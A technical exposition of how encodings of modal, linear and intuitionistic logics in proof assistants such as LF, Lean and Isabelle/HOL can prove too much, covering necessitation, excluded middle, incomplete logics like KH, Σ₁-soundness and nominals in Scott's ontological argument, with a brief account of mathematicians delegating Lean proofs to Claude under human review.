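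Implication introduction (`impI`) is correct for local consequence, because if ψ is true at every world where φ is, then φ ⊃ ψ is true at every world. It is incorrect for global consequence, because □p follows globally from p but p ⊃ □p is not valid. Necessitation under assumptions (`nec`) is correct for global consequence but not for local, so the signature above goes wrong by combining the two rules. Avron and colleagues prove that `nec`, with the same type, belongs to a faithful encoding of global consequence if the rest of the signature contains only axioms and modus ponens. LF still contains the function that takes a proof of A to a proof of □A, but no constant turns that function into a proof of A ⊃ □A.

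Benzmüller's shallow embedding quantifies over worlds separately in the premise and the conclusion of the necessitation rule. A formula is valid if it is true at all worlds, and the host logic can prove that if φ is valid, then □φ is valid. Premises stated as valid are global, meaning they are assumed to be true at all worlds. A user could therefore misread a checked proof of □p from p in this form as support for p ⊃ □p, which it doesn't provide.

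Textbooks have made the distinction easy to miss. *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic* (Wen, 2020) lists the belief that necessitation works like modus ponens as one of these mistakes. In propositional logic, a derivation can use its premises in the same way as axioms. If we allow this in a modal logic with necessitation, □p follows from p in two lines. But as Wen points out, it can be raining today without that being necessary.

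Wen counts six ways of dealing with this in the literature. They differ in their effect on the deduction theorem, which states that if ψ is derivable from φ and other premises, then φ ⊃ ψ is derivable from the other premises alone. The deduction theorem is the counterpart of `impI` for axiomatic systems.

| Definition | Treatment of necessitation | Deduction theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted | The book defines theorems only, not derivations from premises | Does not arise |
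| Classical | Applies to premises too | Needs a different form or extra conditions |
| Ternary | Applies to global premises but not to local ones | Splits into two theorems |
| Reduced | ψ follows from premises if an implication from finitely many of them to ψ is a theorem | Holds almost by definition |
| Bounded | Applies only to lines derived from no premises | Holds |
| Deflationary | The rule disappears, and every axiom with any number of boxes in front is an axiom | Holds |

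Wen proves the last three equivalent and reports that the reduced definition is the most popular. A book that uses this definition can state necessitation as a step from φ to □φ with no side condition, because its derivations never contain premises. Someone who copies that step into a framework with assumptions gets the faulty `nec`, although the book contains no error.

### Keeping assumptions out of necessitation

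Miculan notes in *A Natural Deduction Style Proof System for Propositional μ-Calculus* that the type theory of the proof assistant Coq has no direct way to express the obvious remedy, which is to require that the premise of `nec` depend on no assumptions. One can check a use of modus ponens from its conclusion and two premises, but checking a use of necessitation requires looking at every assumption in the proof above it. The repairs put information about those assumptions into the types.

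One repair uses separate judgements for truth and validity. In the following version, the axioms, including K, become constants of type `valid`, while `impI` and `impE` keep their old types and so apply to `true` only:

```
valid : form → type
mpV   : ΠA:form. ΠB:form. valid (imp A B) → valid A → valid B
nec   : ΠA:form. valid A → valid (box A)
use   : ΠA:form. valid A → true A
```

In the faulty proof, the assumption `u` has type `true A`, but `nec` now needs an argument of type `valid A`, so line 2 is a type error. `u` cannot be converted to the required type, because `use` converts `valid` to `true` and nothing does the reverse. A term of type `valid` can therefore never contain an assumption of type `true`.

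A user can still assume `valid p` and derive □p from it, which is correct for a global premise, so the encoding handles both kinds of premise at once. Avron and colleagues prove that their two-judgement encoding of axiomatic K exactly matches the relation with two kinds of premise, which is the ternary definition in the table. According to Wen, few textbooks have adopted this definition because it looks so unusual. For natural deduction, Avron and colleagues use a third judgement, which covers derivations without box introduction.

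The other main repair attaches a world to every judgement:

```
world : type
true  : world → form → type
impI  : ΠA:form. ΠB:form. Πw:world.
          (true w A → true w B) → true w (imp A B)
nec   : ΠA:form. (Πw:world. true w A) → Πw:world. true w (box A)
```

To make an assumption, one has to choose a world variable w and assume that the formula is true at w. The premise of `nec` has to hold for an arbitrary world. If we try to repeat the faulty proof, we get as far as

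```
impI p (box p) w (λu : true w p. nec p (λv : world. ?) w)
```

The question mark must be replaced by a term of type `true v p`, but the only assumption available is u, of type `true w p`, so the step cannot be completed. More generally, Avron and colleagues show that w is the only free world variable in a canonical proof of type `true w A`. A proof for a new world v therefore cannot use anything assumed at w.

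These "worlds" are only a device for tracking assumptions. The signature has no accessibility relation, and `world` has no constructors, so its only members are variables. The method therefore also suits logics without possible-worlds models, and it extends to rules that allow some assumptions and exclude others. Miculan applied it in Coq to the μ-calculus, a logic with a least fixed point operator that is used to verify processes. The elimination rule for this operator has a subproof that may use only one particular assumption, so the encoding places the subproof at a new world where only that assumption is available. His adequacy theorem, whose published proof is a one-line sketch, states that a formula is derivable in the μ-calculus if and only if the corresponding Coq type has a member. It therefore establishes adequacy at the level of "same theorems".

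Avron and colleagues also describe a variant in which a second judgement applies to proofs instead of formulas. `nec` then takes a proof of A together with evidence that this proof uses no assumptions. Constants build this evidence for axioms and for each rule, but no constant builds it for a variable, so the faulty step fails again. They warn that the user must never assume such evidence. Under the hypothesis "u uses no assumptions", the type checker would accept `nec` applied to u. Faithfulness theorems generally cover only contexts of a stated form, and an extra hypothesis or axiom can put a proof outside those contexts.

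For axiomatic K, all three methods have been proved to yield the same theorems. Each has also been proved to match derivations one to one with canonical terms and to respect substitution. In *Mechanizing Metatheory in a Logical Framework*, Harper and Licata define an adequate LF encoding by these last two properties.

Some calculi allow necessitation under assumptions but also add a □ to each assumption. If A follows from B₁, …, Bₙ, then □A follows from □B₁, …, □Bₙ. Applied to the trivial derivation of p from p, this rule gives □p from □p, which is harmless. It too is awkward to encode, because it changes all the assumptions at once. *Modularisation of sequent calculi for normal and non-normal modalities* (Lellmann and Pimentel, 2016) breaks the rule into steps that each move a single formula along a list of sequents, then encodes the result in linear logic. *Extending a Logical Framework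 with a Modal Connective for Validity* (Matthews, 1997) changes the framework instead.

### Assumptions that a proof must use once

In LF, a variable represents an assumption, and a term may contain the same variable several times or not at all. The encoded logic therefore inherits contraction, which lets a proof use an assumption repeatedly, and weakening, which lets a proof ignore one. Most logics have both, so inheriting them usually saves work.

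Linear logic has neither. It treats assumptions as resources, and a proof must use each of them exactly once. The formula A ⊸ B means that one can consume an A to get a B, and A ⊗ B means that one has both. Suppose we encode their introduction rules in the usual way:

```
lolliI  : ΠA:form. ΠB:form. (true A → true B) → true (lolli A B)
tensorI : ΠA:form. ΠB:form. true A → true B → true (tensor A B)
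```

LF then accepts both of these:

```
p ⊸ (p ⊗ p):   lolliI p (tensor p p) (λu. tensorI p p u u)
p ⊸ (q ⊸ p):   lolliI p (lolli q p) (λu. lolliI q p (λv. u))
```

If p stands for having one euro, the first formula turns one euro into two. The second lets us throw q away.

Counting atoms shows that linear logic proves neither p ⊸ (p ⊗ p) nor p ⊸ (q ⊸ p). For any chosen atom, that atom has count 1 and all other atoms have count 0. The count of A ⊗ B is the sum of the counts of A and B, and the count of A ⊸ B is the count of B minus the count of A. If every assumption is used exactly once, each rule for ⊸ and ⊗ keeps the total count of the assumptions equal to the count of the conclusion. A theorem has no assumptions, so its count must be 0 whichever atom is chosen. But p ⊸ (p ⊗ p) has count 1 for p, and p ⊸ (q ⊸ p) has count −1 for q.

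*Higher-order representation of substructural logics* (Crary, 2010) repairs the encoding without changing LF. It represents linear logic proofs as terms, and one judgement assigns each term its formula. A second judgement, `linear (λx. M x)`, holds when the term M uses x exactly once. The introduction rule for ⊸ requires both judgements. For pairs, one linearity rule requires x to be linear in the left part and absent from the right, and another requires the reverse. Pairing u with itself satisfies neither rule, so the first bad proof fails. The second fails because no rule makes v linear in the term u.

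Linear logic has a formula 0 for falsehood, from which anything follows, and a proof from 0 may discard unused resources. Crary needs two linearity rules for such a proof, one for variables that are linear in the term that proves 0 and one for variables that don't occur in that term. He shows that a single rule counting every variable as linear would let the term that proves 0 use a variable several times.

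The usual adequacy theorem also fails here, for a less worrying reason. The formula ⊤ can use up any assumptions. Given one assumption x, linear logic has two derivations of ⊤ ⊗ ⊤, depending on which side uses x, but LF has only one typing proof for both. Crary restores the one-to-one match by pairing each typing proof with a proof of linearity for every linear assumption. Ordinary adequacy still holds for theorems, because they have no assumptions.

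One could instead use a host that has linear assumptions itself, such as the extension Linear LF, but Twelf, the proof assistant for LF, did not support it at the time of Crary's paper. Another option is to represent the list of assumptions as explicit data, which works but loses some of what LF provides automatically. Crary's method doesn't cover ordered logic, where the position of an assumption matters, because it checks each assumption separately.

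### Excluded middle

Constructive logics, such as the intuitionistic logic of the previous section, omit excluded middle because a constructive proof of a disjunction has to establish one of its sides. Likewise, a constructive proof that something exists has to provide an example. If we represent constructive "or" and "not" by the corresponding connectives of a classical host, the law comes with them. In Isabelle/HOL this is unavoidable, because a proposition there is one of two truth values. Lean's basic rules for ∨ and ¬ are constructive, but its library derives excluded middle from an axiom of choice. Suppose `Program` is a type of programs and `Halts e` means that program e eventually stops. Lean accepts

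```
theorem halts_or_not (e : Program) : Halts e ∨ ¬ Halts e :=
  Classical.em (Halts e)
```

This statement is trivial when read classically, but when read constructively it would provide a method for deciding whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. The statement looks the same under both readings, so the reader has to check whether the proof used the axiom, for instance from a report of the axioms it depends on.

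Comparing the host's rules for the connectives with those of constructive logic is also not enough, because the connectives can have the same introduction and elimination rules in both classical and constructive logic. For example, Avron and colleagues mention that Gentzen's first natural deduction system for classical logic took excluded middle as an axiom.

Giving the constructive logic its own connectives doesn't always help. The previous section showed how Peirce's law gets from a classical framework into an intuitionistic logic through the rule ⊃I. Excluded middle can get in the same way, if the host applies it to statements of the form ⟦A⟧. Here ⊥ is absurdity and ¬A abbreviates A ⊃ ⊥:

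```
1.  ⟦A⟧ or not ⟦A⟧           excluded middle in the host
2.  if ⟦A⟧:       ⟦A ∨ ¬A⟧   by the rule for ∨
3.  if not ⟦A⟧:   ⟦A⟧ ⇒ ⟦⊥⟧  since ⟦A⟧ is false
4.                ⟦¬A⟧        from 3 by ⊃I
5.                ⟦A ∨ ¬A⟧   from 4 by the rule for ∨
```

The encoding goes wrong at line 4. In the host, the falsity of ⟦A⟧ is only an assumption, but ⊃I turns it into a constructive proof that A leads to absurdity.

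How much this matters depends on the claim. Valery Glivenko proved in 1929 that classical and intuitionistic propositional logic prove the same negated formulas, so a classical host proves no additional propositional claims of the form ¬A. Disjunctions and existence claims require more care.

A classical host can represent intuitionistic logic safely if the translation doesn't identify the two kinds of "or" and "not". One such translation uses stages of knowledge, which resemble possible worlds. Once an atomic statement is true at a stage, it remains true at all later ones, and ¬A is true at a stage if A is true neither there nor at any later stage. Writing w ≤ v when v is w itself or a later stage, we get two translations of p ∨ ¬p:

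```
host's own connectives:   p ∨ ¬p
with stages:              p w ∨ (∀v. w ≤ v ⟶ ¬ p v)
```

The host proves the first. It cannot prove the second, because a model with two stages refutes it. Suppose p is not true at w but is true at a later stage v. Then ¬p is not true at w either, because p becomes true at v. The host still applies excluded middle to `p w`, but that yields only "p is true at w or p is not true at w", and "p is not true at w" is weaker than "¬p is true at w".

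## Truth in all models and existence of a derivation

The translation with stages takes the meanings of "or" and "not" from the models of intuitionistic logic, without using that logic's rules. If a host proves the translation of a formula, the formula is true at every stage of every model. That the formula has a derivation in intuitionistic logic is a separate claim, although people say "φ is a theorem" for both.

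The shallow embeddings of modal logic work the same way. Benzmüller defines validity as truth at every world of every model, even in his deep embedding, which doesn't represent derivations. When Isabelle/HOL accepts a proof that a formula is valid under either kind of embedding, it has checked a claim about models. Benzmüller also gives automated proofs that the embeddings agree, but these relate one definition of truth to another.

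To get from truth to a derivation we need a completeness theorem. K has one, so the following argument is correct:

```
1.  The host proves that φ is valid.     the kernel checks this
2.  φ is true in every model.            if the host is right about models
3.  K derives φ.                         from 2, by the completeness of K
```

The kernel's verdict covers only line 1. For some logics line 3 is false.

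### An incomplete modal logic

The logic GL, which formalises reasoning about provability, adds one axiom to K. George Boolos and Giovanni Sambin studied a slightly weaker logic, here called KH, whose axiom has "if and only if" in place of the inner "if … then":

```
GL:   □(□p ⊃ p) ⊃ □p
KH:   □(□p ↔ p) ⊃ □p
```

GL derives □p ⊃ □□p. KH does not, but every model structure that suits KH makes this formula true. Both facts have short proofs.

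A frame is a set of worlds with an accessibility relation, and w → x means that x is accessible from w. A frame validates a formula if the formula is true at every world under every valuation. We first show that every frame that validates the KH axiom is transitive, and so validates □p ⊃ □□p.

Suppose a frame is not transitive, so that w → x and x → y but not w → y. Start a set D with the world y alone, and keep adding any world v such that w → v and v → d for some d already in D. Let p be false at the worlds in D and true everywhere else, and take any v with w → v. If some member of D is accessible from v, then v is in D. Conversely, if v is in D, then v is not y, because y is not accessible from w. So v was added by the rule, and some member of D is accessible from it. Therefore p and □p have the same truth value at v, and □(□p ↔ p) is true at w. But x is in D, so □p is false at w, and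 the KH axiom fails there.

To show that KH doesn't derive □p ⊃ □□p, we need a model in which every instance of the KH axiom is true at every world but this formula is not. Here is one:

```
worlds:          0, 1, 2, …  and  0*, 1*, 2*, …
accessibility:   n  → m     if m < n
                 n* → m     for every m
                 n* → m*    if m ≥ n − 1
valuation:       p is false at 0* and true elsewhere;
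                 all other atoms are true everywhere
```

The world 0* is accessible from 1* but not from 2*. So □p is true at 2* and false at 1*. Since 1* is accessible from 2*, □□p is false at 2*, and □p ⊃ □□p fails there.

The axiom holds in this model because the modal language can describe only those sets of worlds that are finite or have a finite complement. In other words, every formula is either true at finitely many worlds or false at finitely many. This property holds for the atoms, and ¬ and ⊃ preserve it. □ also preserves it. If φ is false at some unstarred number and k is the smallest such number, then □φ is true at 0, …, k and nowhere else. If φ is true at all unstarred numbers, then φ is false at only finitely many starred ones, and so is □φ.

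Now suppose □φ is false at some world w. We need a world accessible from w at which φ and □φ differ in truth value, because then □(□φ ↔ φ) is false at w too. If φ is false at an unstarred number accessible from w, then the smallest number at which φ is false is also accessible from w, and □φ is true there. Otherwise w is starred and φ is true at every unstarred number, so there is a last starred world M* at which φ is false. Then (M+1)* is accessible from w. At (M+1)*, φ is true and □φ is false, because (M+1)* → M*. So every instance of the axiom is true at all worlds in the model. Modus ponens and necessitation preserve truth at all worlds, so every formula that KH derives is also true at all of them. Hence KH does not derive □p ⊃ □□p.

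Suppose someone encodes KH shallowly by assuming its axiom for every φ, where φ ranges over all functions from worlds to truth values. The host can define the set D used above:

```
D v  :=  ∀S. (S y ∧ (∀a b. R w a ∧ R a b ∧ S b ⟶ S a)) ⟶ S v
```

It can then substitute λv. ¬D v for φ, carry out the argument about transitivity, and prove the artifactual theorem □φ ⊃ □□φ for every φ. Like the proofs that use nominals, this proof refers to particular worlds, here w and y.

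Replacing the axiom by a condition on frames doesn't help, because KH and GL have the same frames, so the encoding would give KH all the theorems of GL. We already know that KH's frames are transitive, and a transitive frame validates GL's axiom if it contains no infinite path w₀ → w₁ → w₂ → …. If a KH frame contained such a path, we could make p false exactly at the worlds where infinite paths begin. Then p and □p would agree everywhere, and the KH axiom would fail at w₀. Conversely, GL derives the KH axiom, so GL's frames validate it.

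Incompleteness affects logics that people use, as well as ones like KH that may look contrived. One example is GLP, which Saitou and Noguchi (2026) mention in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. GLP extends GL with infinitely many provability operators and helps analyse the strength of arithmetical theories. No class of frames characterises it, but it is complete for a topological semantics, which is technically hard to work with.

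### Mechanised completeness theorems

For a complete logic, a proof assistant can check the proof that every formula true in all models has a derivation. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (Bilotta, 2025) describes HOLMS, a library of just under six thousand lines for the proof assistant HOL Light. The library defines modal formulas, their models and an axiomatic calculus separately. It contains proofs that, for K, T (K with □φ ⊃ φ), K4 (K with □φ ⊃ □□φ) and GL, the calculus derives exactly the formulas that are valid in the matching class of models. It also includes decision procedures and a program that constructs countermodels.

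For GL, Saitou and Noguchi prove in Lean 4 that derivability in the axiomatic calculus is equivalent to derivability in three sequent calculi and to truth in all finite GL models, including those whose worlds are the numbers 0, …, n−1.

Completeness can be hard to mechanise even when the proof on paper is routine. The hybrid logic L(∀) adds nominals and a quantifier over worlds to modal logic, so "this is world w" is a formula of the language. Alex Oltean defined the logic in Lean in 2023 and proved it sound, but left completeness unfinished. *Finishing Oltean's Completeness Proof in Lean 4 for Hybrid Logic L(∀)* (Ericson, 2026) completes it. The proof builds a model out of consistent sets of formulas and needs nominals that don't yet occur in those sets. One can reserve an infinite supply for the starting set, but not for the set built for an accessible world, which must contain χ whenever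 the previous set contains □χ. For every nominal j, the formula j ⊃ j is a tautology, so □(j ⊃ j) is a theorem. The new set therefore contains j ⊃ j for every j, which leaves no nominal unused. The unproved lemma that would have supplied unused nominals at this point was false. The finished proof uses variables for worlds instead.

For higher-order logic, completeness depends on which models are allowed. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) represent the formulas and models of core HOL, and a natural deduction calculus for it, inside Isabelle/HOL. They prove that the calculus derives a formula from a set of premises if and only if the formula is true in all Henkin models of the premises. In a Henkin model, function variables need not range over every function.

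With standard models, where function variables range over every function, a sentence can be true in every model of some premises and still have no derivation from them. For example, the premises could be the sentences "there are at least n individuals", one for each n. Every standard model of these premises has infinitely many individuals, so some function from individuals to individuals is injective but misses a value. Dedekind's axiom of infinity is a single sentence stating that such a function exists. The calculus does not derive it from the premises, because a derivation could use only finitely many of them, and those are all true in some finite model. The axiom is false in that model, since every injective function from a finite set to itself reaches every member.

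### Truth in the natural numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for addition, multiplication and order, and an induction axiom for every formula of its language. We can number all finite strings of symbols, which turns statements about derivations into statements about numbers. Con(PA) is the arithmetical sentence stating that no number codes a derivation of a contradiction in PA.

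Saitou and Noguchi prove in Lean that PA is consistent, so Con(PA) is true. They also prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA does not derive Con(PA), and show that PA does not derive the negation of Con(PA) either. If someone encodes PA shallowly, reading each formula as a statement about Lean's natural numbers, Lean will accept a correct proof of Con(PA) even though PA has no derivation of it.

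Unlike KH, PA has a completeness theorem, by which every sentence true in all models of PA can be derived from PA in first-order logic. The shallow encoding uses only one of these models. There must be others in which Con(PA) is false. These contain extra elements after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in each such model an extra element meets the definition of a code for a derivation of a contradiction, although no real derivation corresponds to it.

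Saitou and Noguchi themselves used the same completeness theorem to prove the second incompleteness theorem, which requires many facts of the form "this weak arithmetic derives that sentence". Proving them by writing derivations would have meant working in a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. Instead, they show that the sentence holds in an arbitrary model of the weak theory and use completeness to conclude that a derivation exists. To their knowledge, theirs is the first full mechanisation of the incompleteness theorems that works entirely in arithmetic. Earlier ones assumed some of the required facts as axioms or replaced arithmetic with a theory of finite sets.

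### Derivations as finite objects

The other option, mentioned earlier for intuitionistic logic, is to treat derivations as data. In the Lean library, `ProofHilbert A` is a type whose members are derivations of A in GL, with one constructor for each axiom and rule. Necessitation needs no side condition because these derivations cannot contain assumptions.

The claim that A has a derivation is now a claim that some finite object passes a mechanical test. Such a claim is a Σ₁ statement, meaning a statement of the form "there is a number n such that C(n)", where a computation that always stops decides whether C(n) holds. A host is Σ₁-sound if every Σ₁ statement it proves is true.

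Let L be the intended logic, and let Check(d, φ) be a test that succeeds exactly when d codes an L-derivation of φ. Then a Σ₁-sound host cannot wrongly claim that φ has a derivation:

```
1.  The host proves: there is a d with Check(d, φ).
2.  This is a Σ₁ statement, so it is true.           Σ₁-soundness
3.  So some number d passes the test.
4.  That d codes a derivation of φ in L.             what Check tests
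```

The strength of the host does not matter here. The host may use excluded middle, the axiom of choice or very large sets, and it may prove that d exists without constructing it. Some of its axioms about infinite sets may even be false. For example, adding either the continuum hypothesis or its negation to the usual axioms of set theory yields no new theorems of arithmetic, so both extensions are Σ₁-sound if the original theory is.

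The converse needs much weaker assumptions. If a derivation exists, any host that can carry out the computation for Check proves that it exists. An encoding through derivations is therefore faithful whenever the host is Σ₁-sound and Check is defined correctly.

A host can prove that a weaker theory is Σ₁-sound. For example, Saitou and Noguchi prove in Lean that PA is Σ₁-sound. But no consistent host of the usual kind can prove its own Σ₁-soundness, since Σ₁-soundness implies consistency. Benzmüller and Kirchner run into this limit when they add infinity and choice to their copy of HOL. They argue that plain Isabelle/HOL cannot prove this version consistent, and they prove it consistent after adding a set-theoretic universe to Isabelle/HOL. Without infinity, plain Isabelle/HOL can prove the calculus consistent using a model with one individual.

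### A consistent host that is wrong about derivations

Consistency does not guarantee Σ₁-soundness. Suppose the host is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), which is the Σ₁ statement that some number codes a derivation of a contradiction in PA. This host is consistent if PA is, because a contradiction from ¬Con(PA) would give a derivation of Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the added axiom is then false, and a flawless checker for this host would accept a one-line proof that such a derivation exists.

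The host also proves, for every sentence φ, that PA derives φ, because everything follows from a contradiction. Yet for each particular number n, it proves that n does not code a derivation of a contradiction. No one could produce such a derivation, and a search for a contradiction in the host would also find nothing.

Robert Solovay proved that the provability logic GL derives a modal formula if and only if PA derives every arithmetical sentence obtained from it by reading □ as "PA derives". Saitou and Noguchi mechanise Albert Visser's generalisation, which also covers theories that are not Σ₁-sound. For PA with ¬Con(PA), the provability logic is GL plus □⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. In that logic □A is a theorem for every A, so a proof in this host that it derives a given sentence is no evidence that it does.

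For K and GL, however, a consistent host is enough if it can prove that the calculus is sound for finite models. Suppose such a host proved that GL derives A when GL does not. By completeness, some finite GL model refutes A. The host can check this model by computation and use soundness to prove that GL does not derive A, contradicting its earlier theorem. This argument relies on every underivable formula having a finite countermodel, and first-order logic, arithmetic and the higher-order modal logic of the ontological argument have no comparable guarantee in general.

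### Writing the derivation out

We can avoid relying on the host by producing the derivation itself. In Lean, a member of `ProofHilbert A` is a particular derivation tree, while the library's `ProvableHilbert A` is the proposition that such a tree exists. One can prove that proposition through the completeness theorem without mentioning any tree. Given a tree, a reader can write it out and check it with a short program that contains only the axioms and rules of GL. This check does not depend on whether the host is Σ₁-sound or even consistent.

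A derivation tree is also useful for computation. If GL derives A ⊃ B, then there is a formula C, using only atoms that occur in both A and B, such that GL derives A ⊃ C and C ⊃ B. The Lean library can compute C from a derivation tree, but not from a proof that uses models. The library has no automatic search for trees, so users have to enter them by hand.

If the host is Σ₁-sound and proves that a derivation exists, we could in principle find one by testing the codes 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the derivation may be far too long to write down. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly if no PA-derivation of G has a code below some huge number N. If there were a derivation with a code below N, G would be false, and PA would have derived a false statement that a finite computation can refute. PA derives no such statement, so G is true. PA can then derive G by checking every code below N, and every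 derivation of G has a code of at least N.

Saitou and Noguchi mechanise this argument with N = supexp(e), where supexp(2) is 16 and supexp(3) is 2²⁵⁶. In their coding, a text of n characters has a code of roughly 2ⁿ. For e = 10⁹, no one could write or read a derivation of G, although a single Lean theorem shows that G has one for every e. They also mechanise a theorem by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski that if PA does not derive a sentence, adding that sentence as an axiom shortens some derivations by more than any computable amount fixed in advance. Requiring explicit derivations therefore excludes some true claims that a strong host can prove in a few lines.

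### Proofs delegated to Claude

Saitou and Noguchi completed formal proofs of both incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and of Solovay's theorem in April 2025, without any AI-generated code. They later delegated proofs to Claude, including much of the proof of a theorem that classifies all the provability logics of arithmetical theories. One of them chose the strategy and wrote the formal statements, then told Claude, for example, to use induction on the rules of a calculus. Proving this theorem and reorganising the code took about three weeks.

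Saitou and Noguchi also tried giving an AI model more of the work, this time to prove in Lean that PA does not derive the termination of Goodstein sequences. These sequences of numbers grow enormously but always reach zero, so this is another case where a statement is true but not derivable. The generated proofs have no gaps and add no axioms. They still don't count the theorem among their results, because a person has yet to finish checking the definitions and statements. A mistake in the definition of derivability would be serious in a proof that something is not derivable. If the definition omitted one of PA's rules, the theorem would become easier to prove, and Lean's kernel would still accept the proof.

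## Objects the intended language cannot name

An encoding can translate every formula correctly and still let the host logic prove formulas that the intended logic does not, because a proof may substitute an object that no term of the intended language denotes. The proof about KH did this by substituting for φ a set of worlds defined through the accessibility relation. KH has no quantifiers over propositions, so in that case the problem can be attributed to the quantifier that the encoding added. The language of Gödel's argument already has quantifiers over propositions and properties, and it is less obvious what a proof may substitute for their variables.

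### Worlds as ordinary objects

The argument needs higher-order modal logic, which has quantifiers over individuals, propositions and properties. In Benzmüller's embedding, a proposition is again a predicate on worlds, and "for every proposition φ" is the host's quantifier over such predicates. A property is a function from individuals to propositions, because an individual can have a property at one world and lack it at another.

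The modal language consists of the terms built from the connectives, □ and ◇, the quantifiers, the argument's special symbols, such as "positive", and variables for individuals, propositions, properties and sets of properties. It also has an equality sign, and two propositions are equal if they have the same truth value at every world. So φ = ⊤ means that φ is true at every world, and φ ≠ ⊥ means that φ is true at some world, accessible or not. But the language has no name or variable for a world, so it cannot express that φ is true at one particular world.

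The host has variables for worlds and can compare their values. If w is a world, x an individual and R the accessibility relation, these are all ordinary HOL terms:

```
λu. u = w                 "being world w"                      a proposition
λz. λu. z = x ∧ u = w     "being x at w"                       a property
λz. λu. R w u             "being at a world accessible from w" a property
```

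The first term is a nominal, and the other two are properties built in a similar way. HOL's rule for universal quantifiers requires only that a term have the right type to replace the quantified variable, and all three do. This is true in both Lean and Isabelle/HOL. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, ported the embedding to Lean without changing any statement.

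A proof can mention worlds and stay within the modal language. Proofs in the embedding constantly use steps such as "let w be a world, and let v be accessible from it", which only spell out the meaning of □. Benzmüller places the boundary at substitution, because substituting a term for φ relies on comprehension, the principle that some proposition is true at exactly the worlds that meet a given condition, here the one the term expresses. Substituting λu. u = w, for example, assumes that some proposition is true only at w, whereas letting w be a world assumes nothing about which propositions there are. The modal language supports comprehension only for conditions that its own formulas can express.

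### Modal collapse at a nominal

We need only a little of Gödel's argument. In Dana Scott's version, as Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013) set it out in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, a being is God-like if it has every positive property. An essence of x is a property that x has and that necessarily implies every property of x. A being has necessary existence if each of its essences necessarily belongs to something. The axioms are:

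- Exactly one of a property and its complement is positive.
- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
- Being God-like is positive, and so is necessary existence.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.

Two theorems follow. Being God-like is an essence of every God-like being (T2), and necessarily a God-like being exists (T3). T3 needs a symmetric accessibility relation. With both theorems we can derive modal collapse:

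```
1.  φ is true at w, and v is accessible from w      assumption
2.  some g is God-like at w                         T3 at v, by symmetry
3.  g has the property λy. φ at w                   from 1
4.  whatever is God-like at v has λy. φ there       from 2 and 3 by T2
5.  something is God-like at v                      T3 at w
6.  φ is true at v                                  from 4 and 5
```

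The property λy. φ is strange because everything has it when φ is true and nothing has it otherwise. But the modal language can express it, so this derivation of φ ⊃ □φ stays within that language.

Substituting λu. u = w for φ then shows, as in the first section, that no world other than w is accessible from w. This substitution is the only step that goes outside the modal language, and the conclusion depends on it.

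### Three kinds of model

Whether that step is legitimate depends on which propositions there are. If we treat a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true, then it depends on which sets of worlds a propositional variable ranges over. There are three kinds of models, which differ in this range.

In a standard model, the variable ranges over all sets of worlds. A Henkin model may restrict each type to a collection of objects, but every HOL term must denote a member of the collection for its type. Benzmüller and Paulson (2009), in *Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory*, describe this as the rule that everything denotes. For any world w, the HOL term λu. u = w denotes the set containing only w, so every Henkin model contains all the nominals, even if it leaves out other sets of worlds.

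In Benzmüller's third kind of model, which we can call an object-language general model, only the terms of the modal language have to denote members of the collections when their variables take values from those collections.

| Model | What "for every proposition" ranges over | Includes "being world w"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | All sets of worlds | Always |
| Henkin | A collection that contains everything HOL can define from its members | Always |
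| Object-language general | A collection that contains everything the modal language can define from its members | Not necessarily |

Every standard model is a Henkin model. A Henkin model becomes an object-language general model if we ignore the types that the modal language doesn't use.

A model with two worlds, w and v, is enough to show the difference. Each world is accessible from itself and from the other, and g is the only individual. There are only two propositions, one true at both worlds and one false at both. Each higher type contains all functions between the collections already chosen. The modal language cannot define anything outside these collections, because its operations never produce a difference between w and v when their inputs contain none. The model is therefore an object-language general model.

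A property is positive if g has it. Exactly one of a property and its complement is therefore positive, and any property that a positive property necessarily implies is positive too. Nothing varies between the worlds, so positive properties are necessarily positive. g has all the positive properties, so it is God-like, and it has each of its essences at both worlds, so it has necessary existence. All of Scott's axioms therefore hold, and so does collapse for both propositions. But v is accessible from w and distinct from it, so the modal axioms do not force each world to be isolated. The host could prove that each world is isolated only because it assumed that "being world w" is a proposition.

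### Quantifiers over individuals alone

If the intended logic quantifies only over individuals, substituting nominals does not let a sound host prove any invalid formula. A model of such a logic consists of worlds, an accessibility relation, individuals, and an interpretation of the predicates at each world. These determine the truth value of every formula, and the definition of truth never refers to a collection of propositions. We can therefore turn the model into a standard model of HOL by adding all functions at every type, without changing the truth value of any encoded formula. If a formula fails in some modal model, its encoding fails in some model of HOL, so a sound host does not prove it.

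A host proof of such a formula may still use nominals in its intermediate steps. These steps are as harmless as the detours in Assaf's theorem, because the formula is true in every modal model. If the logic has a completeness theorem, the formula also has a derivation in that logic.

This protection ends when a user assumes an axiom "for every φ" in the host, because the theory then contains a quantifier over propositions even if the intended language has none. The encoding of KH went wrong in this way. The truth value of a formula with such a quantifier depends on which propositions the quantifier ranges over. Adding the nominals to that range can make a true universal statement false or a false existential statement true.

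### Defining nominals inside the language

In standard models, the modal language can do much of the work of nominals by itself. Benzmüller gives these definitions, with symbols in place of the words used here:

```
somewhere φ   :=   φ ≠ ⊥
elsewhere φ   :=   ∃ψ. ¬ψ ∧ somewhere (ψ ∧ φ)
atom ψ        :=   somewhere ψ ∧ ¬ somewhere (ψ ∧ elsewhere ψ)
```

The second formula is true at a world if some proposition ψ is false there and true at a world where φ is true. The two worlds must be different, because ψ is true at only one of them. In a standard model, any two worlds differ in the truth of some proposition, so "elsewhere φ" is true at a world exactly when φ is true at a different world. An atom is then a proposition that is true at exactly one world. For an atom ψ, "φ is true at the world of ψ" can be written as somewhere (ψ ∧ φ).

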